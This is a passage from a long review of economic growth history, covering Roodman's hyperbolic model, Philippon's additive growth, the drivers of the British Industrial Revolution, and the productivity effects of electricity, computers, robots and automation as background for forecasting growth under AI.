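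Roodman chose this form for the random term partly for convenience. Substituting X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into a process familiar in finance, whose probabilities have an exact formula. He could therefore look for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make each observation as likely as possible given the one before. The drawback is that B now governs the shocks as well as the growth, and he warns that the model may misjudge how random history was. In simulated histories with a known B, his estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method.

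For the real history, B is estimated at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of world output multiplies the growth rate by almost 1.5. Starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Growth on the smooth version of that curve would pass 30% a year around 2040. If the equation continues to hold, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

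| Data used | B | Median date for infinite output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred: from 10,000 BC, one observation per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Preferred, with early output scaled down | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, with early output scaled up | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From one million BC, one observation per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From one million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
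| Preferred, but ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's output series, from 10,000 BC to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

B is above zero in every row, but the date at which the model reaches infinity is less robust. One of the forecast dates has already passed. In the preferred series, adding the 19 years after 2000 made the date 16 years later. When Roodman fitted population alone, the median date was 2175. The model fitted output per person so badly that the typical simulated history reached infinity before 6600 BC.

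Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation leaves out something that eventually matters, and he suggests three candidates. Investment takes time, but in the equation output feeds back into growth instantly. People would change how much they save and consume if growth became very fast. And the economy depends on a limited flow of usable energy. In a related model, he added natural resources that production depletes, and output shot up and then collapsed to zero.

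He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. Output might increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or it might crash. He also argues that steady growth, rather than acceleration, needs explaining. In standard models, growth is steady only if some input, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, growth typically either dies away or accelerates. In one of his simulations, an economy that started with 0.03117 units of most inputs took off around 1800, while one that started with 0.03107 never escaped poverty.

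### Objections to the smooth curve

Much of the ancient data is guesswork. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak confirmation because, as Roodman explains, the estimators have copied and adjusted one another's figures. Copied errors can persist for a long time. Hanson's figure of half a million people for his hunting era goes back to a 1984 calculation by Kenneth Weiss, but the land area and population density Weiss stated multiply to 9.65 million. The income figures are even less reliable. Because Roodman ties income to population between Maddison's dates, his series shows income per person falling during the century of the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe.

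He replies with the rescaled rows in the table. Shrinking the earliest output figures by almost two-thirds, or nearly tripling them, moves the date by only three or four years. This addresses the possibility that the early estimates are all too high or all too low, but it gives less assurance about errors that vary between millennia, which could change the shape of the curve.

Ben Garfinkel argues in his essay on whether economic history points toward a singularity that the data cannot distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate revolutions with fairly steady growth between them. In Roodman's own series, output grew by an average of 0.083% a year both from 4000 BC to 1 AD and from 1 AD to 1500. The economy was about ten times larger at the midpoint of the second period than at that of the first, so a B of 0.55 would have made growth roughly three and a half times faster in the second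 period. Nearly all of the acceleration in the series comes before 4000 BC or after 1500.

Random shocks partly answer this. The model allows for long spells of bad luck, and most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. The model also gives a mechanism for the smooth curve, whereas separate revolutions each need an explanation, and Roodman appeals to Occam's razor against assuming a complete break between past and future. But his own checks give Garfinkel some support. When Roodman predicted growth at each date by fitting the model only to earlier data, growth in the first century of the Industrial Revolution was higher than predicted, as it would be if something new had started.

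The most damaging evidence against the curve is that growth since 1960 has been lower than it predicts. World output rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019, which should have more than tripled the growth rate, but growth fell from about 4.9% a year in the 1960s to 3.7% after 2000. A curve that reaches infinity in 2047 needs growth of about 9% in 2026, nearly three times the IMF's forecast. Keeping B at 0.55 but starting from the actual growth of 3.5% in 2025 would delay infinity until about 2077. Roodman acknowledges the shortfall but thinks it is hard to rule out that steady growth is a temporary departure, lasting a century or so, from a longer acceleration. Two more decades of growth near 3% would make that much harder to believe.

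### Growth by equal steps

In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2023) questions even the assumption that modern growth is exponential. In his model, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by a constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage as in the usual model. If American TFP was 1 in 1947, it has gained about 0.025 every year since. That was growth of 2.5% at first, but only 1.25% once TFP had doubled. If he is right, the slowdown that economists have puzzled over for decades comes from adding the same amount to a larger total.

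He tested how well each model would have forecast American TFP since 1947 from earlier data. In forecasts 20 years ahead, the exponential model's typical error was 11% of average TFP and the additive model's was 7%. Luck is unlikely to explain the additive model's advantage. In simulations where growth really was exponential, the additive model had as large an advantage as in the actual ten-year forecasts only about 2% of the time, or 4% in simulations that happened to include a slowdown.

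Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, extend the American data to 2022 and start with 90% of the weight on the exponential model. The weights barely change until the 1970s, partly because the speed-up in TFP in the 1930s resembles exponential growth. By the end of the data, nearly all the weight is on the additive model. The additive model also has smaller ten-year errors in 22 of 23 countries. The exception is Ireland according to the text, but Greece according to the table of errors. Taiwan's productivity rose in a nearly straight line during its years of "miracle" growth, while the evidence for China is ambiguous. Long-range predictions from the Survey of Professional Forecasters also match the additive model better, so forecasters may already have been allowing for falling percentage growth.

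These tests are stronger than any available for ancient history, because they use better data and evaluate the models' forecasts. But they compare only two models. Jones and colleagues say they could not reject a curve that bends upward more gently than an exponential.

Over longer periods, a single straight line does not fit TFP. Philippon finds that the annual gain in TFP rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930. With TFP in 1930 set to 1, the gain was roughly zero before 1650, 0.001 a year until 1830, 0.005 until 1930, and 0.042 after that. He associates the last two increases with general-purpose technologies, meaning inventions such as electricity that change production in most industries.

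The early breaks rest on a rough proxy, because before 1930 the series uses British output per person with no measure of hours. The change around 1650 may therefore partly reflect people working more. The series also switches from Britain to the United States in 1930, where it has its largest break. That break is real enough, since American data alone have one in about 1933. But in the American estimates by Jones and colleagues, the annual gain rises about 3.5-fold, from 0.02 to 0.07 on their scale, compared with ninefold in the combined series.

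Philippon sums up this history in a simple model. In most years TFP rises by the same amount as before, plus or minus noise. Each year there is also a small chance, at most 1%, that a new technology resets the gain to a fraction of current TFP. The fraction was 0.35% in 1650, 0.94% in 1830 and 4.4% in 1930.

### Three forecasts for this century

The three accounts measure different things, so their fits can't be compared directly, but their implications differ enough to compare. Hanson and Roodman fit total world output, which includes population growth, while Philippon follows productivity at the technological frontier.

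| | Growth modes (Hanson) | Hyperbola (Roodman) | Additive growth (Philippon) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth rate if nothing new happens | Roughly constant once a mode is established | Rising, to about 9% in 2026 and 30% around 2040 | Falling: US output per person from about 1.3% a year in 2020 to 0.8% in 2100 |
| Next acceleration | A jump, with most dates between 2032 and 2162 | Continuous, with no separate jump | A break, with at most a 1% chance each year |
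| Growth afterwards | Output doubles in somewhere between days and four years | No limit within the equation | After a break like 1930, TFP growth starts at 4.4% and then declines |

The additive column assumes a constant population and uses Philippon's method for turning TFP into output. It puts American output per person in 2060 at 1.59 times its 2020 level, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76. The exponential model gives a doubling, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6.

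So far the additive model has the best recent record. It implies American TFP growth of about 0.9% in 2025, close to the official estimate of 0.8%, although a single year proves little and the official series differs from the one he used. But nearly all the data that favour the model come from after 1930, within one of the model's eras, so they are good evidence about growth between breaks but almost none about the next break.

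Additive growth is therefore compatible with a future acceleration. A 1% chance of a break each year implies about a 52% chance of one by 2100. The three breaks since 1500 suggest a lower annual rate, which implies about a 35% chance. Someone can accept all of Philippon's evidence and still expect growth to speed up if they think machines able to do most human work would be a technology on the scale of electricity. However, even a repeat of the 1930 break would raise growth in output per hour to only 6% or 7% a year at first. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is less than a quarter of the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

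## What made growth speed up in the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is the only change of growth mode for which good records of wages, prices, rents and population survive, so economists can use it to check how much machines contributed to the acceleration and what else the acceleration required. Most of the evidence comes from Britain, where industrialisation began.

### A slow acceleration

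*British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) gives the following growth rates for England up to 1700, Great Britain up to the 1850s and the United Kingdom from 1870.

| Period | Output (% a year) | Population (% a year) | Output per person (% a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1600s–1650s | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 1650s–1700 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1750s–1800s | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
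| 1800s–1850s | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1950–73 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 1973–95 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

At its early eighteenth-century pace, British output would have taken about 140 years to double. A century later it was doubling about every 33 years, which was still slower growth than world output has today.

Output per person had grown just as fast in the late seventeenth century, but population was falling slightly then, which left more land and equipment for each person. After 1750, population and income per person rose together and kept rising.

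Economists used to think the acceleration was much sharper. In 1981 Charles Feinstein estimated that TFP growth jumped from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% in 1801–30. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley then showed that the output figures behind this estimate were too high, because earlier researchers had adjusted money incomes with an unsuitable price index. Using later data, *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) puts TFP growth at only 0.19% a year in 1800–30. It rose to 0.46% in 1830–56 and 1.34% in 1856–73, about a century after the most famous inventions.

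English productivity started growing long before the Industrial Revolution. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, infer productivity from wages and population. If land is fixed and productivity constant, more workers means less land for each of them and lower wages. The Black Death of 1348 and later plagues halved England's population, and real wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. After that, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between wages and population implied, so productivity must have risen.

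Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by 2% a decade (95% range 1–4%) until 1800 and by 5% a decade (3–8%) from 1810 to 1860. They estimated the 1600 date from the data but fixed the second break at 1810 in advance, so their work is not independent evidence for that date.

Other methods give somewhat different results. In Broadberry's growth accounts, TFP starts rising in the 1640s, but it grows by only 0.36% a year between the 1830s and 1860s, compared with 0.49% in the late seventeenth century. An older series by Gregory Clark shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, though Bouscasse and colleagues attribute part of the gap to an error in one version of his data. The evidence that productivity growth began in the seventeenth century is therefore fairly good, but the size of the later acceleration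 depends on the method.

### Steam arrived early and mattered late

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) gives figures for how slowly it spread. The costs below are for a textile mill in an area with cheap coal, except in 1760, when the engines were still used to pump water out of mines.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Annual cost of one steam horsepower |
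| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

Steam only caught up with water power in 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. The early engines used too much coal. Watt's engine cut the coal needed for the same work from 30 pounds to 12.5, and high-pressure engines cut it to 5 in the mid-nineteenth century. These engines needed much better boilers, and engineers put far more effort into them after 1850, once physicists had worked out why high pressure saved fuel.

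To estimate steam's contribution to growth, Crafts multiplies the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income earned by steam equipment, then adds the savings from cheaper steam. For example, the annual cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910, after adjusting for inflation. Multiplying the difference by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives a saving of about £38 million, or 1.8% of national output. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

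Steam, including railways, added 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth from 1760 to 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, 0.20 from 1830 to 1850 and 0.38 from 1850 to 1870. Crafts estimates that steam's main effect came about 80 years after Watt's engine. Even at its peak, steam accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour.

These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as factories clustering in cities because they no longer needed a river. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power, but may have been considerable afterwards.

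Although steam played a small role, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004) attributes all of the acceleration in labour productivity to technological change as a whole, in a separate calculation that includes the new technology built into equipment.

### How machines changed cotton spinning

Spinning turns loose fibres into yarn by stretching and twisting them. A traditional cotton wheel had one spindle, so a worker made one thread at a time. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the mid-1760s, let one person turn many spindles at once. Samuel Crompton's mule of about 1779 carried its spindles on a moving carriage that stretched and twisted the fibres on the way out and wound up the yarn on the way back. In *The Spinning Mule* (1970), Harold Catling estimated the hours of labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton.

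| Method | Hours per 100 pounds |
| --- | --- |
| Hand spinning in India, eighteenth century | More than 50,000 |
| Crompton's mule, 1780 | 2,000 |
| Mule with 100 spindles, about 1790 | 1,000 |
| Power-assisted mule, about 1795 | 300 |
| Automatic mule, about 1825 | 135 |

The first step, a 25-fold reduction, is the least certain because it compares Indian hand spinners with British machine operators. In *After the great inventions*, Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) concluded from 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery that historians have overstated the gain from the first machines. They find that larger gains came later, as the machines became bigger and faster and took fewer workers to run.

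The spinning mule spread much faster than steam did. According to contemporary estimates gathered by Maw and colleagues, its share of Britain's machine spindles rose from about 1% in 1784 to 90% in 1811, although the 1811 figure comes from the mule's inventor, Samuel Crompton, who was then seeking compensation from Parliament.

Improvements in spinning had little effect on overall economic growth because spinning was a small part of the economy. Catling's figures imply that the hours needed to spin a pound of cotton fell by about 6% a year between 1780 and 1825. An industry that makes up 3% of the economy and improves at that rate adds only about 0.2 percentage points to overall productivity growth. As late as 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13% of British workers (Crafts 2014, *Industrialization*), and most services outside transport had hardly changed.

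### High wages, cheap coal and useful knowledge

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that people invented the new machines in Britain because the machines were profitable to use there. In the late eighteenth century, a labourer in southern England earned 8.3 grams of silver a day, compared with 3.3 in Strasbourg and 1.7 in the Yangzi region of China. Coal in western Britain cost less than a sixth of what it did in Antwerp. A machine that saved labour by burning coal could therefore be profitable in Britain but not elsewhere. Allen calculates that buying a spinning jenny returned 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France.

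Crafts finds the high-wage explanation appealing but incomplete. Much of the difference in returns between England and France came from the price of the spinning jenny, which was 840 pence in England and 1,450 in France. At the English price, a French buyer would have earned a 24% return. English wages were already high enough to make a jenny profitable by 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves built one, so high wages don't explain the timing of the invention, though they may explain why people adopted it.

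Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, gives more weight to knowledge. In his account, the Enlightenment encouraged people to experiment, work on practical problems and publish what they found. British scientists and inventors met in learned societies and could call on skilled craftsmen to build and improve their designs. This fits the evidence that small improvements mattered more than the original spinning machines, and that steam power was delayed until the science it needed had developed.

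The cotton inventions are hard to explain with Mokyr's account because they needed little science. Crafts adds that most of the small improvements were anonymous, which makes them hard to connect to Enlightenment ideas. The timing is also a problem if productivity began rising in 1600, before the Enlightenment. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at earlier developments, including printing and the spread of literacy, the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and the expansion of trade.

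The two accounts are compatible, since inventors could have used better knowledge to respond to high wages, but they have different implications for another acceleration. If Allen is right, it depends largely on whether new machines cost less than the workers they replace, and rich countries with high wages should adopt them first. Mokyr's account puts more weight on how automation affects research, and it implies that cheap machines would give growth only a temporary boost if they didn't change the pace of discovery.

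### Escaping the limits of land

In *Malthus to Solow* (2002), the economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott describe the Industrial Revolution as a switch between two methods of production. The old method uses land and the new one does not:

Old method: output = A₁ × K^a × L^b × R^(1−a−b)

New method: output = A₂ × K^θ × L^(1−θ)

K, L and R are again capital, labour and a fixed amount of land, while A₁ and A₂ measure how productive the old and new methods are. Both rise over time. At first A₂ is so low that nobody can make a profit with the new method. Once A₂ is high enough, firms start to move workers and capital into the new method, and growth depends less on land.

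Bouscasse and colleagues find strong support for a shift of this kind. They estimate that land's exponent in English production fell from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 in 1860. Doubling both labour and capital raises output by 38% at the earlier value and by 64% at the later one. They estimate that productivity grew by 5% a decade after 1810, but this figure rises to 16% if they hold the exponent constant. Most of the apparent speed-up in productivity growth under a constant exponent therefore comes from land becoming less of a constraint on output.

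Coal made this escape possible. People had previously relied on land for firewood, animal feed and food. Energy use in England and Wales rose more than tenfold between 1700 and 1850, almost entirely because of coal. Bouscasse and colleagues emphasise the steam engine, but steam supplied too little power before 1830 to explain much of the earlier change. Burning coal for heat may better explain the early decades, since coal already provided half of all energy in 1700 and nearly four-fifths in 1800. The method Bouscasse and colleagues used could not detect an earlier shift away from land, because it assumes that land's exponent was constant until about 1770.

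Bouscasse and colleagues also find that real wages stagnated in the late eighteenth century because rapid population growth held them down while land was still scarce. Some economists instead think that the owners of machines took most of the gains, and see this as a precedent for AI.

Hansen and Prescott's model assumes that A₂ rises at a fixed rate, so it does not explain why the new method improved. But it shows how growth can speed up when a scarce input such as land stops limiting production, and then settle at a new constant rate. Today's closest equivalent to land is human labour. If the parallel holds, machines that replaced human labour could start a new growth mode without causing hyperbolic growth.

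### Population and education

Oded Galor and David Weil add education to the feedback between population and ideas that Kremer described. In the model in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), a larger population improves technology faster. Rapid technological change makes education more valuable, because educated people adapt to new methods more easily. Parents eventually choose to have fewer children and educate each one more. Technology then improves faster still, while slower population growth allows income per person to keep rising.

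British population growth followed the expected pattern, rising until the early nineteenth century and then falling as incomes continued to grow. Education fits the expected pattern less well. In Broadberry's growth accounts, it added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth in output per person from the 1450s to the 1640s, 0.02 from the 1690s to the 1830s, and 0.30 from the 1830s to the 1860s. Schooling may have helped productivity start growing in the seventeenth century and keep growing in the nineteenth, but it contributed almost nothing during the classic Industrial Revolution.

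Population size cannot explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain either. A theory based on population alone would have predicted that it would begin in China, which produced about a third of the world's industrial output in 1750, compared with about 2% for Britain.

### Why the acceleration ended

Population can drive an acceleration in growth only if higher output leads to more people, who might then have new ideas. This stopped happening during the demographic transition, when societies moved from large families and high death rates to small families and low death rates. In the late nineteenth century, richer people began to have fewer children rather than more. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that this was because education had become more valuable and women had gained more say within marriage. British output per person grew about three times as fast in 1950–73 as in the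 early nineteenth century, yet population grew less than half as fast.

This could plausibly explain why growth at the technological frontier levelled off, but the timing fits only loosely. Figures quoted by Crafts show American TFP growth rising from 0.4% a year in 1855–90 to 1.5% in 1905–27, so growth kept accelerating for decades after the link between income and births had reversed. Ideas must also have become harder to find, since growth eventually stopped accelerating even as the number of researchers rose.

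The link between income and population had also been weak in England for centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population would have taken 116 to 354 years to recover half of the loss. On these estimates, rising incomes explain at most about half of the increase in population growth between the early eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Such a slow response could still matter over thousands of years, so Kremer's theory may be right about the very long run, but it is a poor explanation for a change that took about a century.

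### Whether machines could restore the feedback

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback that the demographic transition broke. If machines could do people's work, including research, society could spend extra output on more machines instead of more people. The feedback could also run faster, since building a machine takes less time than raising a worker. Epoch AI makes a similar argument, and formal models that treat machines as labour show the conditions under which it holds.

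The weak population response in England makes the Industrial Revolution a less useful precedent for this argument, because most of the British acceleration seems to have had other causes. But the argument's logic does not depend on that precedent. If machines could replace workers and researchers, labour would become an input that can be accumulated.

Davidson's feedback would fail if people remained essential to enough of the work. A century after Watt's patent, almost half of Britain's steam power was still in mining and cotton, and farming and most services barely used it. If AI spread as unevenly, human labour would still limit output. The feedback would also weaken if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose faster than the number of machine researchers could.

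Another fixed input could replace labour as the limit on growth, since machines need energy, minerals and space. If such an input had the same exponent as land had in 1860, doubling everything else would raise output by only 64%. Diminishing returns would then slow growth unless technology improved quickly enough to compensate. Britain avoided this problem with land because it had coal.

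## Growth after electricity, computers and robots

Machines kept replacing human labour after the Industrial Revolution, but growth in the richest countries eventually stopped accelerating. Charles Jones shows in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American income per person has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, a roughly twentyfold increase. Over that time Americans adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet, but none of these seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. Many of them automated parts of research as well as production, Jones writes in an article discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

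### The American record by period

Average growth has been steady, but productivity growth has varied widely. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) reports the TFP estimates below, which are by the economist Robert Gordon. The last column shows growth in output per hour, calculated by dividing TFP growth by its share of that growth.

| Period | TFP growth (% a year) | TFP's share of growth in output per hour | Growth in output per hour (% a year) |
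| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1890–1920 | 0.46 | 31% | 1.5 |
| 1920–70 | 1.89 | 67% | 2.8 |
| 1970–2014 | 0.64 | 40% | 1.6 |

Income per person grew more steadily than output per hour, partly because the average person worked fewer hours in the middle period and more after 1970, when many women took paid jobs.

In the figures that Bakker and colleagues prefer, total factor productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year in 1899–1941 to 1.98% in 1948–60 and peaked at 2.21% in 1960–73. Growth then slowed sharply. It revived between about 1995 and 2004, especially in industries that use computers heavily, and then slowed again. Output per hour grew by 1.5% a year in 2007–19, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is about the same rate as Gordon's estimates imply for 1890–1920.

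### Electricity and the redesign of factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Electric motors replaced this system between 1880 and 1930. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output that factories got from the same labour and capital.

That extra output came slowly because it depended on rebuilding the factory. As David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, known as group drive. The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. One department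 could also stop for alterations without shutting down the rest.

Few owners wanted to scrap a working plant for these advantages, and power from central stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Electricity supplied just over half of the power in American factories in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing TFP had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a shared cause.

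Changes in the labor market, as well as electricity, may have raised productivity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which contributed to the rise in productivity.

The effect on the whole economy was much smaller than the effect on factories. David and Wright had earlier compared industries and found that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) multiplies that figure by manufacturing's share of the economy, about 30%, to get about 0.7 points of overall growth. Electrical equipment contributed another 0.3 points, for a total of about one point a year in the 1920s. Electricity had added much less in the previous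 two decades. Even one point may be too high, because Bakker and colleagues ran a similar test on better data and rejected the claim that electricity drove TFP growth indirectly through the industries that adopted it.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel later used a growth account to measure how much computers, software and communications equipment contributed to growth. They multiplied the growth in each kind of equipment by the share of national income it earned, then added the TFP gains from making computers more cheaply. For example, equipment that earns 4% of income and grows by 15% a year adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

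Using Sichel's update of these accounts, Crafts reports a contribution of about 0.7 points a year from 1974 to the mid-1990s and more than twice that in 1996–2000. The contribution of TFP in the rest of the economy also rose, from 0.51 to 1.13 points. Some of that increase may have come from the economic boom of the time, and some from companies reorganising work around their computers.

Crafts concludes that computers had contributed more to growth than steam, and at least as much as electricity, over comparable periods. He thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers so soon. But the comparison may favour computers, because statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality but have no such adjustment for steam engines or electric motors.

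Part of the delay may also come from how statisticians measure investment. Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units of output. The company buys new software and assigns ten employees to redesign its procedures. National accounts mostly do not count better procedures as investment, so measured output falls to 90 and productivity seems to drop by 10%. Once the redesign is finished, the same 100 people make 115 units. Measured productivity is then 28% above its low point, and the whole rise appears as TFP growth because the accounts left out the earlier investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs like the letter J, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

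Electrification fits this account well, since factories needed new layouts before they could benefit much from electric motors. David argues in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* that computers similarly needed many further innovations before they could raise measured productivity.

The J-curve is a good reason not to judge a new technology by its first decade, but it is much less likely to have hidden a lasting acceleration for half a century. This is because uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising relative to output. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that counting this investment for computers and software would put American TFP in 2017 about 16% above the official level. Even if the whole gap had built up since 1995, it would add only about 0.7 percentage points to annual TFP growth.

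### Industrial robots

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) examines industrial robots in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. The data cover 14 industries, mostly in manufacturing but also agriculture and utilities (Graetz and Michaels, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?*, 2015).

Comparing industries that bought many robots with those that bought few could be misleading, because industries that are already growing fast may buy more robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore used a measure called replaceability, which is the share of an industry's working hours in 1980 that went to occupations robots could later take over, at least in part. An industry that employed many welders had more to gain from robots than one that employed few. Replaceability would isolate the effect of robots if it affected productivity only through them. That is a strong assumption, because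 the same industries may also have benefited more from other new machinery.

Graetz and Michaels estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, or about 5% in total over 14 years. The annual figure is close to the 0.38 points that steam added in Britain at its peak, even though robots were a small share of equipment. IZA's *Robots at Work Boosting Productivity Without Killing Jobs* puts them at just over 2% of capital. Graetz and Michaels found no significant effect on total hours worked or on the labour share, although low-skilled workers seem to have lost hours.

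### Did later inventions matter less?

Gordon thinks growth slowed after 1970 because later inventions were less important. He describes the period from 1891 to 1972 as "one big wave" that came from a few clusters of great inventions, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and petrochemicals. Many of the changes they brought, such as replacing a city's horses with motor vehicles or connecting its houses to electricity, could happen only once. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that computers transformed a narrower part of life, mainly communication, entertainment and office work, so the revival in growth that began in the 1990s was short.

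Bakker and colleagues reply that great inventions were never as dominant as Gordon suggests. They divided the economy into 38 sectors and traced just under 40% of TFP growth in 1899–1941 to the technologies on his list. Their contribution rose from about 0.3 percentage points a year in 1899–1909 to just over 0.8 in 1929–41. Much of the remaining growth came from sectors such as construction, farming and food. Bakker and colleagues credit an American economy in which efficient firms readily displaced inefficient ones.

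This reply weakens Gordon's explanation of the wave more than his explanation of why it ended. Crafts's accounts challenge the second explanation more directly. Computers accounted for about as large a share of growth in output per person in 1974–90 as electricity did in 1899–1929, so a weak leading technology is probably not the whole reason growth slowed. Philippon's additive model can also explain the slowdown without assuming that inventions became less important.

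### What automation has contributed since 1950

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much automation of every kind has contributed to growth in American business, whereas studies of single technologies leave out most of the machines that have replaced human work.

In their model, production consists of many tasks, and either workers or machines can do each one:

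Output of a task = (machines × productivity of a machine) + (workers × productivity of a worker)

Firms automate a task when machines can do it more cheaply than workers. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3. Every task is therefore essential, and the least productive tasks are weak links that limit total output.

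Computers provide some evidence that the elasticity is low. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. But computers' share of American business income rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

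Switching a task from workers to machines adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machines improve faster than the workers would have. This leads to Jones and Tonetti's main equation:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machine advantage

Baseline growth is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, plus any general improvement in the economy. The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

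To use the equation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks firms had automated in each decade. They used OpenAI's Deep Research, a language-model tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They instructed it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do, then estimate how automated each task was at different dates. The average task in private business was 33% automated in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Firms therefore automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

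Output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in the labour share, grew by 2.3% a year. As machines take over tasks, more workers are available for each remaining task, which strengthens the weak links. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect is 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points a year. Subtracting it from 2.3% leaves baseline growth of about −0.1%. Since TFP grew by 1.2%, improvements in machines must have contributed about 1.3 points. Dividing that by capital's 35% share of income gives a machine advantage of about 3.6 points a year before rounding.

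Jones and Tonetti treat that figure as a minimum. They assume that the tasks firms automate use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks left to people. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

They then calculate how much slower TFP would have grown if firms had automated no new tasks after a certain year but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

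| Sector | Last year of new automation | Actual TFP growth (% a year) | Machine advantage (points a year, at least) | TFP growth lost (at least) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All private business | 1950 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 50% |

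If firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950, total factor productivity (TFP) in private business would have grown by less than 0.2% a year through 2023, 87% less than it actually did. Machines would have become extremely good at the same third of tasks, and those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero. Because firms kept giving machines new tasks, capital's share was still 42% in 2023.

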